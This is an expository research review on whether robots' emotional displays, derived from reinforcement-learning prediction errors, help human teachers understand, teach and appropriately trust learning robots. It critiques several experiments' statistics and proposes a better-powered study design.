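People may not understand a robot better even when its emotional display accurately reflects its learning and is easy to read. Only a few experiments have let people watch or teach a robot whose emotional displays came from its own learning. Most of these experiments asked people what they thought of the robot, which is easier to measure than what they knew about it.

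### What would count as understanding

An experimenter can test how well someone understands a learner by asking how much it has learned, what it will do next, or why it made a mistake. The experimenter can then check the answers against the learner's records.

Hilpert and colleagues asked 34 onlookers to estimate, in percent, how much of the task each robot had learned. The researchers used the answers mainly to check that viewers noticed the learning at all, but comparing each estimate with the robot's actual progress could also give every viewer a score. For example, if a robot would succeed in 12 of 20 test runs without exploration, its progress is 60%, and a viewer who says 75% is wrong by 15 points.

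To test predictions, the experimenter can pause the robot before a move and ask viewers what it will do. If it is about to choose one of five objects, guessing will be right 20% of the time. To test explanations, the experimenter can show a wrong move and ask whether the robot was exploring or believed the move was its best. The answers can be checked against the program's record of which moves were random picks. The clips should contain equal numbers of exploratory moves and mistaken choices, because if 80% of the wrong moves were exploration, a viewer who always answered "exploring" would score 80% without understanding the robot.

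People may be able to predict a robot's next action without knowing whether it is exploring or how much it has learned. For example, someone who sees a robot look at a blue ball can predict that it will point to the ball. Someone else may judge correctly that the robot has learned about half of the task but fail to predict a single move. Broekens and Chetouani's argument for emotional displays is mostly about progress and mistakes.

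Questionnaires often measure how well people feel they understand a robot. In *CoRI* (2025), a study of how robots can communicate their intentions during physical contact, 16 people each completed 18 trials. After every trial, they rated statements such as "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action" from 1 to 7. Someone who was confident but wrong would also choose 7. Confidence is worth measuring because it probably affects whether someone steps in, but testing whether it is justified requires comparing people's predictions with what the robot does.

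### A robot that always smiles

If a designer makes a robot smile all the time, regardless of its prediction errors, people may well like it more and believe more readily that it is learning. Their belief will often be correct, because most robots in such experiments do learn.

An experimenter can separate belief from accuracy by including robots that do not learn, for example because their learning rate is 0. In the made-up results below, viewers see equal numbers of learning and non-learning robots and say whether each one is learning.

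| Display | "It is learning", for robots that learn | "It is learning", for robots that do not | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Constant smile | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Informative display | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The constant smile raises average belief that the robot learns from 50% to 75%, but people are no better at telling robots that learn from robots that don't. The informative display leaves average belief at 50% and makes people much more accurate. If the experimenter had tested only robots that learn, the constant smile would seem to raise correct answers from 60% to 85% and would beat the informative display.

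How much people like a robot is even weaker evidence that they understand it. In Rogel and colleagues' study, people found Reachy Mini more trustworthy the more positive its expression was, although its gestures had nothing to do with learning. Designers should therefore expect people to prefer an expressive robot whether or not its expressions are informative.

### The iCub that looked before it pointed

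Matarese and Sciutti (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, tested emotional displays on the iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. The robot faced the participant across a table with five balls in a row, and had to learn to point to balls in a sequence the investigator had fixed. The 23 participants, whose average age was about 27, used a joystick to give it feedback on a continuous scale from −100 to +100.

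Each participant taught the robot in two sessions. In the mechanical session it simply pointed to the balls it chose. In the expressive session it also gave three kinds of cue, which a program selected using the prediction error:

- **Gaze.** The robot looked at the ball it had chosen before pointing to it.
- **Hesitation.** When it was uncertain, it first moved its hand about in mid-air.
- **Face.** Its expression depended on whether the prediction error was positive, negative or neutral, and was meant to show how satisfied it was with the result.

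In the mechanical session, people on average began their feedback halfway through the pointing movement. In the expressive session, they began while the robot was looking at the ball and were already giving relevant feedback when it started to point. They had therefore worked out the robot's choice earlier. This improvement in predicting the next action shows in people's behaviour, not just in their opinions.

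The gaze explains this improvement better than the face does. The robot learned from the person's feedback, so it could not compute the prediction error for a move until the feedback arrived, and the face appeared too late to speed up that feedback. Faces shown after previous moves could at most have made people more attentive. A lamp beside each ball might have worked as well as the gaze, and either cue would work on a robot that pointed in a fixed order and never learned. The result agrees with Thomaz and Breazeal's earlier finding that gaze helps people who teach a learning agent, but it does not show that the participants knew how the learning was going.

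Matarese and Sciutti do not report the order of the two sessions. If everyone had taught the mechanical robot first, practice could also have made people faster in the second session. But practice alone would not explain why their use of the joystick changed sharply at the moment the robot moved its eyes.

In questionnaires after the sessions, participants rated the expressive version of the robot significantly higher on five measures. The last column of the table divides t by √23, which gives the average difference in units of its standard deviation across participants.

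| What people rated | t(22), ignoring the sign | p | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to feel pleasure | 3.49 | 0.0020 | 0.73 |
| Ability to feel joy | 4.54 | 0.0001 | 0.95 |
| Anthropomorphism (how human-like it is) | 4.57 | 0.0001 | 0.95 |
| Animacy (how alive it seems) | 5.86 | below 0.0001 | 1.22 |
| Likeability | 2.22 | 0.0367 | 0.46 |

Most of these differences are large for such a small experiment. The difference in likeability is the weakest and would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five measures, which requires a p-value below 0.01. But none of the five measures concerns how well people understood the robot. The higher ratings for joy show that people noticed the expressive behaviour and were more willing to believe that the robot could feel, which carries its own risks. The Godspeed questionnaire, one of those used, also has a scale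 for perceived intelligence, which is closer to a judgment about learning, but Matarese and Sciutti do not list it among their significant differences.

In the abstract, the researchers conclude that showing the robot's internal state through an emotional response is enough to make it transparent to its teacher. At the end of the paper, they claim only that the anticipatory gaze was enough for people to understand the robot's intentions. Their data support only this narrower claim. Gaze, hesitation and face all changed together between the sessions, so the experiment can't show what each contributed to the ratings. To find out, the researchers would have needed versions of the robot with some of the cues and not others, or eight versions to test every combination.

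### Hesitation and faces that people misread

A later paper on the iCub, *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues, 2021), came closer to separating the cues. People again taught the robot, with their feedback as its reward. The researchers conclude that teachers understood the learning process better when the robot was expressive, and that people preferred it to a mechanical one. But they also found that movements revealed the robot's internal state more effectively than facial expressions did. Gaze showed well what the robot intended to do next, while hesitant movements sometimes led people to misinterpret its action.

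This doesn't fit well with the idea that emotion is what makes a learner transparent. The gaze worked better than the face, even though the face was the most clearly emotional cue and gaze isn't an emotional expression in any ordinary sense.

The earlier experiment suggests how showing hesitation can go wrong. People gave the iCub negative feedback while it was still moving its hand in the air, before it had visibly chosen a ball, and they gave more of it before wrong choices than before correct ones. Matarese and Sciutti suggest that people noticed the robot needed help and wanted to tell it something. People may instead have taken the hovering hand for the start of a choice and objected to it. The difference in feedback fits this second explanation slightly better, because it suggests that people saw hints in the movement of which ball the robot would choose.

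A gesture meant to inform the teacher drew criticism before the robot had acted. If the program counted this criticism as reward, the robot would learn from a judgment of its hesitation as if it were about its choice. A program could avoid some of this damage by ignoring feedback that comes too early. Matarese and colleagues report finding a reliable time window for recording feedback.

The faces caused a different misunderstanding. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, who built on this work, people interpreted the iCub's expressions as reactions to their feedback, although the expressions were also linked to the learning process. This mistake is easy to make because the feedback is part of the prediction error. For the last ball in a sequence, where no later reward counts, the error δ is the feedback minus the old estimate. Suppose the estimate for the last ball starts at 0 and the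 teacher gives +50. Then δ = 50 − 0 = 50, and the robot looks pleased, which to the teacher looks exactly like a response to praise.

Later in training, the two interpretations predict different displays. If the robot expects 80 for the ball and the teacher gives +50, then δ = 50 − 80 = −30, and the robot looks displeased after being praised. If it expects −80 and gets −50, then δ = −50 + 80 = 30, and it looks pleased after being scolded. The teacher learned the wrong rule early on, when it worked, and may now conclude that the robot is faulty or contrary.

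### Hope and fear in Mastermind

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried to prevent this confusion by giving the robot separate emotions for the two purposes. In their Mastermind study, the robot expressed joy or sadness in response to the teacher's rating, and hope or fear to show how settled its estimate was. It opened its posture for joy and hunched forward for sadness, each with a matching sound. It pointed quickly and firmly for hope, and indecisively for fear. In an earlier online study, *Evaluation of a Humanoid Robot's Emotional Gestures for Transparent Interaction* (2021), 28 people had rated the robot's colours, icons, movements and gestures for the emotions and intentions they perceived.

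Another 28 people took part in the teaching experiment at the University of Naples, 14 in each group. Three-quarters of them had some previous experience with robots. One group taught a robot that showed only joy and sadness, and the other taught a robot that also showed hope and fear. The experiment therefore tests whether adding hope and fear helps. It can't show whether a robot that shows emotions is easier to understand than one that doesn't.

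After 10 to 15 minutes of teaching, participants answered three questions about transparency. None of the answers differed significantly between the groups.

| Question | Joy and sadness only | All four emotions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot learn from your feedback? | Half said yes | 75% said yes, according to the paper | 0.18 |
| What did you expect of the robot after your feedback? | 64% expected it to understand what to do next | 78% expected this | 0.65 |
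| How well did the robot meet your expectations, from 1 to 5? | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.07 |

The 75% can't be exact, because 75% of 14 people is 10.5. Even if 11 people said yes, compared with 7 in the other group, the p-value would be 0.24 by Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers. The test results are therefore a better guide than the percentage.

The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. If half of one group said yes, more than 90% of the other would have to say yes for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the third question, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 1.3 points on a five-point scale, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

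The first question would be flawed even with more participants. Both robots learned from the ratings, so "yes" was the correct answer for everyone, and a robot that always smiled could have scored just as well. The second question did not test a prediction, since the experimenters did not compare what people expected with what the robot did next. Answers to the third question, about how well the robot met expectations, also depend on what those expectations were. Someone who expects very little may give a high rating to a robot they don't understand at all.

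The task also involved little learning for participants to understand. The code was two balls in up to three colours, regardless of order, so there were only six possible codes. A robot that crossed off each rejected code would need 3.5 attempts on average and never more than six. A participant who saw the robot find the code could reasonably conclude that it had learned, without knowing anything about how its estimates had changed.

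Angelopoulos and colleagues also compared people's ratings of the robot. On the scale from −3 to 3, the robot with two emotions averaged 0.09 and the robot with four averaged 0.93 (p = 0.07). The researchers had predicted that people would empathise more with the second robot and rate it more favourably. They call this prediction confirmed, which is too strong for a result that misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They also measured empathy only before the experiment, as a general trait, and the two groups scored almost the same, at 3.2 and 3.1. The higher ratings might reflect sympathy for the robot, or they might mean that it happened to guess better.

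Some participants also changed how they taught during the session, 2 of 14 in the first group and 6 of 14 in the second (p = 0.1), which could be a sign of understanding. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute such changes to the transparency of the system. One person in the second group gave an average rating of 2.4 over the first five attempts and −0.8 afterwards, and explained that positive reinforcement works between humans "but not with robots". This theory was wrong, or at least far too general, because the robot used positive ratings in the same update as negative ones. A change of strategy shows that a teacher has drawn some conclusion, but an experimenter still has to check whether it is correct.

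All of these differences favour the robot with four emotions. This is only a mild reason for optimism, because the measures come from the same 28 people and are probably related. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that they need a larger and more varied group. They also conclude that emotional expressiveness is essential for transparent learning, but their experiment is only consistent with that conclusion and does not support it.

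### What researchers have measured since

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have used answers scored as right or wrong to test whether emotions computed from a robot's learning help people understand it better. The Furhat experiment, which gave viewers a button to stop the robot, provides evidence mainly about trust. When Hilpert and colleagues proposed Insight in November 2026, they wrote that researchers had simulated emotions from reinforcement learning but had not yet used them to correct teachers' misunderstandings. The experiments with the iCub and the Mastermind robot came close to doing this, but neither compared teachers' beliefs about the learning with the robot's records.

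Some recent studies test only whether people recognise a robot's emotions. Corte Vargas (2024), in *Designing Emotionally Expressive Behaviors for an Appearance-Constrained Robot*, varied the motion, light and sound of a small wheeled robot without a face. The robot's speed affected how much joy people perceived, and the pitch of its sounds affected how much surprise and fear they perceived. Koppers (2025), in *Optimizing Multimodal Emotion Expression for an Appearance-Constrained Robot*, combined such cues to express joy, sadness, anger and fear, and recognition was statistically significant for three of the four. These results help designers of robots without faces, but they do not show that someone who recognises the robot's joy can say what it has learned.

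*Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a test closer to what a teacher needs. People listened to a robot's sounds and judged whether it had accomplished its task, was progressing or was stuck. The robot used their feedback to learn which sounds to make, and afterwards people classified its state significantly better. Because the test measured whether people's answers were correct, always sounding cheerful would not have improved the robot's results. How similar the learned sounds were across people depended strongly on the robot's initial settings, so sounds trained by one person may mean little to another.

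The same method would suit an emotional display, but the designer would first have to define "stuck", because a learner can keep failing while it is still learning.

Other researchers have let the robot show its knowledge directly. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot a number puzzle. After every fifth round of teaching, the robot filled in a three-by-three grid using what it knew so far. Unlike a sad face, the filled cells let a teacher see which part of the puzzle the robot still had wrong.

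Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measure in bits how far a teacher's estimate of the learner's knowledge falls behind what the learner knows. Suppose a robot starts with many possible rules for setting a table, and a second teacher helps it rule out three-quarters of them while the first is away. The first teacher still thinks all the rules are possible, which is four times as many as remain, so the gap is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

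The robot can close the gap by telling the teacher something it has learned. It can either summarise its own belief or choose the statement that best corrects what it thinks the teacher believes. In a simple two-dimensional illustration with a gap of 2 bits, the summary reduces the gap by 0.68 bits and the chosen correction closes it completely. Both statements are true, but the summary mostly repeats what the teacher already knows.

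Mirenzi and Admoni tested both kinds of statement with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each participant took turns with a simulated second teacher, whose lessons were hidden behind a screen. In the versions with statements, the robot started each of the participant's rounds by showing two arrangements and marking the one it believed was better. The participant then had to complete the sentence "The robot believes ..." before continuing.

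With the chosen corrections, the robot's final knowledge was closer to the true rule than without statements (a standardised difference of 0.30, p = 0.006) and closer than with summaries (0.24, p = 0.018). When the researchers counted only improvement during the participants' own rounds, the corrections still did better than no statements (0.24, p = 0.038) but not better than summaries (0.07, p = 0.476). These outcomes measure understanding indirectly, through what people taught. The participants also rated how much the robot had learned about each object, and comparing those ratings with its actual knowledge would be a more direct test.

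A display of prediction errors resembles the summary, because the robot computes it from its own learning without accounting for what the teacher already knows. The robot might show strong joy at something obvious to the teacher and show nothing about something the teacher misunderstands. Even a display that perfectly reflects the robot's learning could therefore do little to correct a misunderstanding.

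More information does not always leave people knowing more, either. *XAI in HRI* (Matarese, 2023), a thesis on robots that explain their decisions, calls for objective measures of how good explanations are. In one of its experiments, people learned to run a simulated nuclear power plant, either alone or with advice and explanations from a virtual agent or the iCub robot. Those who learned alone caused more anomalies during training but gave more correct answers in the final test. Matarese attributes this to people exploring less when they had an expert at hand. The result applies only partly here, because participants were learning about a power plant rather than about a robot's learning. But asking them only whether the explanations were satisfying would not have revealed the difference in test answers.

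The videos that Hilpert and colleagues made for *Can You See How I Learn?* would be a convenient starting point for testing emotional displays, because every viewer can see exactly the same learning. When people teach the robot themselves, those who see different displays give different feedback, and the robots then learn differently. In the Mastermind study, for instance, the two groups may have been judging robots that had made different progress. In a video test, some viewers would see the robot with no emotional display, some with its own, and some with one recorded during another robot's training. If the other robot's display raised viewers' scores as much as the robot's own, the benefit would not come from information about this robot's learning.

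Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. The best statements improved the table-setting robot's knowledge by a standardised effect of about 0.3. If the real emotions improved scores by 0.3, an experiment with 23 people who each saw both versions would detect the improvement only about 28% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 90 people.

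## Whether people teach the learner better

A teacher who understands a robot better does not necessarily teach it better. An emotional display improves teaching only if it gives the teacher information that the robot's behaviour doesn't already give, and the teacher can act on it. Suppose a robot makes an odd move, and stepping in would save it ten attempts if the move is a mistake but add ten if the robot is exploring. The teacher should then step in only if a mistake is more likely than not. If a display correctly raises the teacher's estimate of that chance from 20% to 40%, the teacher understands the robot better but should still do nothing. An estimate of 90% would justify stepping in, but the display still doesn't help if the teacher has no way to stop the robot.

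### Teaching a robot three colours

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens ran the most direct test of whether emotions computed from prediction errors improve teaching. They had 61 adults teach a NAO, a 58 cm humanoid robot, the colours red, green and blue. The robot asked which colour to make its eyes, the participant named one, and the robot lit its eyes in one of the three colours. It then asked whether the colour was right.

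The robot learned with SARSA. Lycklama à Nijeholt (2023), in a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the settings: a learning rate of 0.5, a discount of 0.9, and a probability of random picks that started at 0.7 and fell to 0.1. Each participant taught one of three versions of the robot:

- **No emotions** (20 people). The robot made neutral remarks such as "Okay" and "Thank you".
- **Emotions** (20 people). It showed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and phrases such as "Hooray" and "This is a bit scary for me".
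- **Emotions with a reason** (21 people). It also named the colour behind its hope or fear, as in "I am hoping for red!"

The robot showed joy after a prediction error above 0.2 and distress after one below −0.2. Before asking for a colour, it simulated its best-rated response to each of the three colours, using only steps it had already observed. It then took the largest error from these simulations, positive or negative, and showed hope if that error was above 0.2 or fear if it was below −0.2. The emotions did not vary in intensity, and the thresholds ensured they would stop once the robot had learned.

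If a correct colour earned a reward of 1, for example, the error would halve with each correct response to "red", as it did at the end of the two-step corridor. The robot would show joy three times and then stop showing it.

The researchers recorded how many rounds the robot needed and which colours people chose. They counted a colour as learned once the robot had shown it correctly, and tracked how often people named a learned colour while others were still unlearned. They also noted whether people switched colours after a success or a failure. Afterwards, participants filled in two questionnaires, from which the researchers used eight scales.

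| Measure | p for a difference among the three groups |
|---|---|
| Share of commands for a colour not yet learned | 0.788 |
| Share of commands for a learned colour while others remained | 0.683 |
| Switching to another colour after a failure | 0.385 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.974 |
| Attractiveness | 0.127 |
| Animacy | 0.052 |
| Novelty | 0.037 |

Neither the speed of learning nor the choice of colours differed significantly. After correction for comparing three pairs of groups, the only significant difference was that people found the robot with emotions more novel than the one without (3.69 against 3.24 on a five-point scale, p = 0.034). This result is weak because the overall tests of the two questionnaires were not significant (p = 0.239 and 0.120) and the correction did not allow for testing eight scales. A higher novelty rating also does not show that the robot was easier to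 teach.

### How much the null result shows

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that for simple tasks, emotional expressions based on reinforcement learning "do not help nor hurt". The data support only the weaker claim that the experiment found no effect on teaching. With 20 people in each of two groups, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, but only about a 15% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, the size of the best result in Mirenzi and Admoni's table-setting study. Even if the two groups had the same average, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.64 to 0.64 standard deviations, a range that includes both a useful benefit and a real harm.

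A larger sample might not have helped, because the teachers had so little influence on the learning. According to the thesis, they could influence only the order of the colours. Their answers about whether a colour was right had no effect, because the researchers had programmed the correct rewards in advance so that the robot could not learn from a misheard answer.

The order in which the teacher names the colours hardly matters. Suppose the robot never repeats a wrong response to the same colour. It is equally likely to find the right response on the first, second or third try, so it needs an average of two tries per colour and six in total, whatever the order. The teacher can only increase that total, by naming a colour the robot already knows. Anyone who has watched the robot's eyes can easily avoid doing so, with or without an emotional display.

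The emotions could have encouraged worse teaching. The robot based hope only on steps it had observed, so "I am hoping for red!" meant that it had already shown red correctly and still expected to be pleasantly surprised by it. A teacher who kindly said "red" would have wasted a turn if the robot had yet to learn another colour. The robot expressed fear about a colour it had got wrong, so a teacher who spared it that colour would have withheld the practice it needed. Lycklama à Nijeholt considered this possibility before the experiment. It does not seem to have happened much, since the group that heard the reasons did not name learned colours too early significantly more often than the group without emotions (p = 0.43).

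The finding that the display did no harm also depends on counting rounds rather than minutes. According to the thesis, the neutral robot outperformed the other two versions because they needed extra movements and sounds to express emotions. In ten minutes, a teacher would get through more rounds with the neutral robot.

Poor readability does not explain the result, because in the debriefing everyone who had taught an emotional robot could identify the emotions it had shown. Two people had also formed theories about what the emotions meant. One thought that the robot struggled with the colours it feared, which was roughly right. The other thought that it feared colours with negative associations, because the only colour it had feared was red. Neither theory would have helped much, since the robot had to learn all three colours.

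### Three conditions for a fair test

Looking back, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens judged the task unsuitable and proposed three conditions for later experiments:

1. **Complexity.** The task is too complex for the teacher to keep track of the whole process easily.
2. **Autonomy.** The robot makes meaningful choices by itself, so that the teacher has occasion to step in.
3. **Useful emotions.** The emotions tell the teacher how to change what the robot does.

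They give two examples of useful emotions. If a robot's fear really signals danger ahead, the teacher can steer the robot elsewhere. If an exploring robot shows hope for something that the teacher knows isn't there, the teacher can stop it. They suggest counting constructive interventions as a better measure of a display's effect.

These conditions are sensible, but the researchers drew them up after a null result, and nobody has yet tested whether displays work when a task meets them. Researchers could also use them to blame the task for any disappointing result. To avoid this, they would need to show before the experiment that the task leaves room for better teaching.

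An older experiment suggests that a robot's emotional displays can change how people teach when they have more to decide. In *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching*, Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues (2011) asked people to demonstrate dances to a robot. After each demonstration, the robot received an accuracy score and commented on it, and the person chose whether to demonstrate the dance again. Some participants heard emotional comments that suited the scores, while others heard comments that were often unsuitable or apathetic. The first group demonstrated the dances significantly more often and more accurately.

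However, the robot was not learning. The researchers had set its dancing and scores in advance, so its emotions could not have shown anyone how well it was learning. The emotions more likely made people try harder. Extra effort would not have helped in the colour task, where a careful command has the same effect as a casual one.

More effort by the teacher is not enough to show that a display helps. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on teaching robots. In some of the studies, gaze or scripted reactions made a robot seem to learn when it did not, and teachers still exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for it.

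### Showing uncertainty or performance

Displays without emotion can also change how much people teach, though not always for the better. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues had people train an agent to play Tetris over seven days. The agent learned to predict its trainer's feedback and chose the move with the highest predicted rating. Some trainers also saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about each move, and others saw a graph of the number of lines it had cleared in each game. The analysis covered 51 people.

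| | No graph (16 people) | Performance graph (16) | Uncertainty graph (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback given | Baseline | 165% more | 390% more |
| Training, in game steps | Baseline | 565% more | 274% more |
| Lines per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

People who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback, but their agents played worst on average. That ranking may be due to chance, because neither graph significantly changed final performance (p = 0.267 for the performance graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph). The increases in feedback were significant in one-sided tests.

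Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the saying "you get what you measure". Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph may have tried to shrink its bars instead of improving the agent's play. These trainers gave feedback in a wider range of situations, including piles of blocks with a hump in the middle, where the researchers think feedback was of little use.

The agent computed its uncertainty as a weighted distance to the three most similar situations in which it had already received feedback, with weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. If those distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 = 3.2. After one press of a feedback button, the current situation joins the list, the distances become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 1.2, whether the feedback was right or wrong.

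An emotional display could have the same effect. The Mastermind robot of Angelopoulos and colleagues looked fearful while its estimates were still changing. A sympathetic teacher might try to calm such a robot by repeating the same rating, which would settle the estimate even if the rating was wrong.

### Correcting what the teacher believes

A different approach is to respond to the teacher's misunderstanding. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, 150 people taught the virtual puzzle robot by showing it three tokens at a time. The tokens varied in shape, colour and size, and the robot learned only from what the three had in common or how they differed. Before each lesson, people typed what they meant to teach. A program then told one group how well this matched what the robot had learned, a second group only whether the robot had learned anything,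 and a third group nothing.

For example, someone might want to teach "different shapes and colors" but show three colours and only two shapes. The robot then learns the rule about colours but not the one about shapes, and the researchers give the lesson a mismatch of 0.5. (Their printed formula would give 0, because it divides by the number of rules learned, not the number intended.)

The robots averaged 10.52 out of 13 in the group with mismatch feedback, 9.54 in the group that heard only whether the robot had learned, and 8.88 in the group without feedback. The advantage of mismatch feedback over no feedback is fairly solid (p = 0.003). Its advantage over the simpler feedback is significant only in the one-sided test the researchers used, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

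The simpler feedback is the closest of the three to an emotional display, since a smile after a lesson would also show the teacher that the robot had learned something but not what it had learned. This kind of feedback did not significantly improve teaching compared with no feedback (p = 0.17).

The researchers claim in their abstract that mismatch feedback also improved people's understanding of how the robot learned, but their questionnaire results do not support this. When asked to rate on a five-point scale whether they had a correct mental model of the robot's learning, people who received mismatch feedback averaged 2.06, compared with 2.28 for people without feedback. The people who received feedback apparently taught better without feeling that they understood the robot better, perhaps because the program stopped them from repeating lessons that had gone wrong.

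A robot can also say how sure it is. In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) proposed that a robot learning to sort cards should begin its statements with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". If it says only that red cards belong in the first pile, the teacher may think it is certain when it is still considering whether the rule concerns diamonds. The paper describes planned experiments but no results.

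A later study, *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), used these confidence phrases in a similar task. It analysed data from 30 people, who each taught three versions of a virtual learner. One version kept a model of what the teacher believed about it. When it detected a likely misunderstanding, it acknowledged what the teacher seemed to be teaching and named a possibility it had not yet ruled out. People then chose more informative cards than they did for a learner without such a model. Because all three versions used the confidence phrases, the study shows a benefit from adapting to the teacher's beliefs but doesn't test whether expressing confidence helps.

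Guidance on how to teach can also improve people's teaching. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), guidance reduced people's teaching error by 83%, while a control group without guidance did not improve significantly. If a designer has only a few minutes with a teacher, a short lesson on teaching might help more than an explanation of the learner's emotional displays.

### When teachers step in

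Some signals help people predict a robot's movements but don't change how accurately people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm towards another hole whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. For some people, the arm exaggerated its path to make its goal clear early, which researchers call legible motion. For others, it took the direct path or a deliberately misleading one.

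Legible motion did not significantly improve people's decisions about when to correct the arm. With only ten people in each of six groups, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The arm's competence had a clearer effect.

| | Arm that would succeed in 25% of trials | Arm that would succeed in 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

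The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent arm and let its mistakes pass. They suggest people expected more of the competent arm and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. A robot that often looks distressed might also seem incompetent, and its teacher might wait too long before correcting it, though nobody has tested this.

Hilpert and colleagues' TOSS framework (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies) describes in more detail what makes teachers step in. It is based on the same 204 answers in which onlookers described how they would help a robot. A trigger is the behaviour that makes someone want to act. It could be a pattern or a single event, people compared it with either the robot's earlier behaviour or the demands of the task, and they wanted either more or less of it.

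The trigger then leads to an objective, such as smoother movement, a completed subtask or better knowledge of the room. The signal is what the teacher does about it, and the strategy is the teacher's general approach. Some people coached the robot step by step. Others wanted to give it new sensors, as an engineer would, or to make the task easier by removing some of the vases.

A display could change the trigger. Insight, for example, is meant to persuade someone who sees a robot wander that the robot is still learning. But a display would not help a person who wants to remove a vase if the experiment provides only a reward button. The researchers have not yet tested TOSS with live teaching or with a display, but TOSS can help designers decide which actions to offer a teacher.

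### An experiment that would meet the three conditions

A suitable experiment could use a simulated cleaning robot in a house with six rooms, each as large as the eight-by-eight grid from earlier. The house would have 384 cells, too many for a teacher to remember everywhere the robot had gone wrong. The robot would keep exploring without waiting for commands. The teacher would know the floor plan and could let the robot continue, block a move, or demonstrate the next five moves. A limit of 30 interventions would force the teacher to choose when to step in.

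Joy and distress alone would not be useful, because a robot that follows a wrong estimate may get the result it predicted and show neither. The robot could also show hope when it takes its highest-rated move, with stronger hope for a higher estimate, and no hope when it explores. If it shows hope on a long detour, it rates the detour as its best route, and the teacher should show it the shortcut. If it shows no hope on the detour, it is exploring or has not learned anything there yet, and the teacher can leave it alone. This hope is different from the anticipated prediction error in the TDRL theory.

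Before recruiting people, the researchers should run the experiment with three simulated teachers. The first can read all the robot's estimates, the second knows only the floor plan and the robot's movements, and the third also sees the emotional display. If the first teacher hardly does better than the second, a display could hardly improve the teaching, as in the colour experiment. If the third does no better than the second, the display adds no useful information, and there is no point in showing it to people.

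The human participants would teach one of four versions:

- a robot without a display;
- a robot that shows its own emotions;
- a robot that shows another robot's recorded emotions, as in the video test suggested earlier;
- a robot with a plain bar that shows the same numbers as the emotions.

A robot's own emotions need to improve teaching compared with no display as well as with the recorded emotions, which may simply mislead people. If the recorded emotions help as much as the robot's own, the benefit comes from encouragement or attention, as it may have with the dancing robot. If the bar helps as much, the benefit comes from the information rather than the emotion.

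To judge individual interventions, the program could copy the robot each time the robot makes an odd move. It would correct one copy, leave the other alone, train both for another 50 attempts and repeat this many times. Stepping in would be right if the corrected copies performed better on average. The researchers could then count missed and unnecessary interventions separately, as Wang and colleagues did. They would need both counts because a display that only makes people step in more often would reduce missed interventions but increase unnecessary ones.

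The main measure should be how well the robot performs after teaching, without help or exploration, from 100 random starting points. Every group should teach for the same number of minutes, so that time spent on slow gestures counts against the display. With 190 people per group, or 760 in total, the experiment would have slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions. If two versions were equally good, it would have about an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, which is the evidence needed to claim that displays neither help nor hurt.

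## Whether people trust the learner to the right degree

A display that makes people trust a robot more is an improvement only if they trusted it too little before. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on an agent and how well it performs. Suppose someone owns two robots with equally many tasks, one that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and one that succeeds at 40%. The owner would succeed at 65% of the tasks and decides for each one whether to leave it to the robot.

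| Display | Tasks left to the 90% robot | Tasks left to the 40% robot | Success over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Makes both robots seem more trustworthy | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Shows which robot is better | 80% | 20% | 72.5% |

The display that raises trust in both robots increases success on the good robot's tasks from 77.5% to 82.5%, but reduces it on the poor robot's tasks from 52.5% to 47.5%. If the owner's own success rate were 80%, this display would reduce overall success from 72.5% to 69.5%. The display that shows which robot is better leaves average reliance at 50%, so a researcher who measured only average trust would think it had no effect.

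A learning robot may succeed at 40% of its tasks in the first week and 90% in the fourth. Its owner should rely on it more as it improves, and an emotional display would help if it showed the owner when to do so.

### Pressing stop when the robot has learned

The Furhat experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues comes closest to testing trust calibration with a display computed from the robot's learning. Participants watched the robot by video call, 36 for each version (speech, faces or a mixture). An interface also showed everyone the target arrangement and the robot's last move. They had to press a stop button once they believed the robot had learned the best route to the target.

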